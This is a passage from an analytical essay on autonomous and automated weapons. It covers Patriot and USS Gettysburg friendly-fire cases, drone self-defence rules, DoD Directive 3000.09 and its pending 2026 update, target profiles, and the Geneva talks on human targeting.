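On 23 March a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad, to cover the many missiles that different countries might use, and a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder was not working, probably because of a power fault, so it did not answer the battery's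 query.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. Their training had covered generic threats, but not how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, giving them better evidence, as waiting would have done with the test car in Tempe. But waiting was risky, because a real missile would have killed them.

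On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate order to attack.

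The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the friend-or-foe equipment, the batteries' poor links to other forces, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. That design suited an expected barrage of enemy missiles, but the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would have been false.

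### The jet from the carrier

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, the USS Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea. The two people in the jet ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired a missile at a second jet and narrowly missed. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with missiles and drones, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

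The Navy reported in December 2025 that the cruiser's friend-or-foe equipment had not been working properly, that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, and that the crew had not challenged the captain's mistaken view of the situation forcefully enough. The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to the captain. This standard is stricter than the one that cleared the Vincennes, and better, because it considers what the crew could have known. An object approaching close to a carrier that is landing its aircraft is very likely to be one of them.

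### A drone with nobody in it

In 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot took it for an Iraqi radar and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. He was entitled to fire because aiming a fire-control radar at an aircraft can be a sign that a shot is coming.

In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Lin (2016) asks whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority if a radar locked on to the drone, and says only that it would depend on the circumstances. The question matters most outside open war, because once two countries are fighting, an enemy radar is generally a lawful target whether or not it threatens anyone.

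Self-defence excuses killing on uncertain evidence because the defender may die if he waits. The case against a drone firing first at a radar is that the drone's operator may be a thousand miles away, so waiting risks only a machine. The radar's crew may only be tracking the drone or warning it off. Suppose that the drone is worth $30 million, that five people work at the radar, and that each life is valued at $10 million. Even if the lives of real attackers count for nothing, the operator should be at least 63% sure of an attack before firing. If their lives are also valued at $10 million each, the operator should never fire first merely to save the drone.

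The first reply is that a drone flies on behalf of a unit. The standing rules give the right of self-defense to the unit, and they count force that impedes the unit's mission as a hostile act. The rules may therefore permit the shot, but that doesn't mean they should, because many missions are not worth five lives.

A better reply is that people may depend on the drone. If it is watching for ambushes ahead of a convoy, losing it could leave the soldiers without warning of an attack. The rules extend self-defence to other US forces in the vicinity, so the operator would be protecting lives. But this argument applies only to drones that somebody urgently needs, and the operator should be able to say who that is.

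The remaining argument for using force to protect drones is that some are very expensive, and an opponent who can shoot them down without risk will probably do it again. In June 2019 Iran destroyed a US Global Hawk worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His decision concerned retaliation rather than self-defence, but it suggests that even a very costly drone does not weigh much against lives.

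Corn argues that soldiers use force as agents of the state, not by a natural right to survive, so the absence of a pilot doesn't settle whether a drone may use force. The state could authorise force to protect its equipment. However, Corn would also tie defensive force to human rights law, which generally allows state agents to kill only to protect life. On that basis, the state should have a drone on a peacetime patrol turn away or jam the radar, or accept losing it. The drone could still shoot at the incoming missile, since that kills nobody.

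### What Directive 3000.09 allows

American policy on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction between equipment and people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define.

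Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds from this review.

| Use of the weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous use only | No |
| Defending bases or vehicles with people in them against equipment, under supervision, in very fast or massed attacks | No |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment, under supervision | No |
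| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | No |
| Selecting and engaging people autonomously | Yes |

A supervised weapon is one whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore pick out and destroy an approaching drone without senior review, as long as someone watching could stop it. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect than the exemption for crewed ones, because it isn't limited to very fast or massed attacks. An exemption removes a layer of approval but leaves the rules of engagement in place, so it doesn't answer Lin's question.

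The Department of Defense gives no reason for limiting these exemptions to equipment, but there are good ones. An incoming missile can't surrender, and it moves too fast for a person to choose each shot. A human target may be a civilian, wounded or surrendering, and a sensor can easily miss any of these.

The line between people and materiel protects people less than it appears to, because equipment often has people inside. In military use, "materiel" includes aircraft and tanks. In 2003, Patriot systems defending troops killed three airmen after the software misidentified their aircraft as missiles. The directive exempts this sort of use. An exemption limited to uncrewed targets would be safer, though the weapon would still have to identify them correctly.

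The review has been less of an obstacle than it sounds. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive should already have been updated. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

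The deadline passed without a published update. Officials were still revising the text in late September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, and no new version appears to have come out since. The 2023 definitions therefore still stand. The memorandum doesn't replace them, because it defines terms such as "controllability" (the ability to monitor and correct a system) but no kind of weapon.

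Sources disagree about what the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asks for a clearer account of a "specific target group". For example, a commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive twenty minutes later. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If it may, the software is selecting the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and count the software that chooses targets as part of the weapon. That seems right, given that the decisive error in Kuwait was a classification.

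### Target profiles

A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an autonomous weapon. The simplest profile is a weight. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes when a load of at least 150 kg presses on it will respond to a tank, but also to a tractor or a school bus. (The directive doesn't cover mines.) The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects radar signals and dives at their source. Newer weapons may use a camera and a neural network trained to recognise the shape of a tank.

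Whoever launches such a weapon chooses the profile, the area and the time, but not the particular object it will hit. The risk depends on what else in the area fits the profile. Few civilians own a military radar, so the Harpy's profile is fairly narrow, although a friendly radar could match it. A profile for people, based on heat and outline, fits a medic or a farmer as well as it fits a soldier.

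Designers could add behaviour to the profile so that the weapon detects signs of hostile intent. The obvious signs to include are digging, running away, carrying a container and watching while holding a phone. Soldiers on the spot have misread these signs, even though they, unlike the weapon, could learn from local people when farmers dig.

### The dispute over human targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects their users can't adequately predict or understand. It wants humans to supervise other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, duration and area of use. It argues partly on ethical grounds that a sensor reading should not decide whether someone dies. Its reasoning is also legal, because whether soldiers may attack a person can depend on what he is doing at that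 moment, and they may not attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

The United States takes the opposing view that existing law requires no human judgment at the moment the weapon strikes. The Pentagon's law of war manual says the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. A commander can follow those rules in advance by finding out who is in the area, choosing a suitable target profile and limiting how long the weapon searches. Artillery crews don't see the people their shells hit either, and artillery isn't considered illegal for that reason alone.

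This argument is convincing for a missile battery at sea. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for people over several hours, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date while the weapon flies. Additional Protocol I requires those in charge of an attack to cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. That duty can do little good if nobody can notice the problem. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most countries have.

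Governments have argued about rules for combat AI in Geneva for 13 years. At the talks in early September 2026, the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from a draft, including a requirement that a human verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The draft also lost its requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post.

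The September talks were advisory, but they could lead to a binding treaty if member states approve one, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Delegations were due back in Geneva in November to decide whether the process should become a formal mandate or a treaty. The head of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said neither the United States nor Russia supports legally binding rules.
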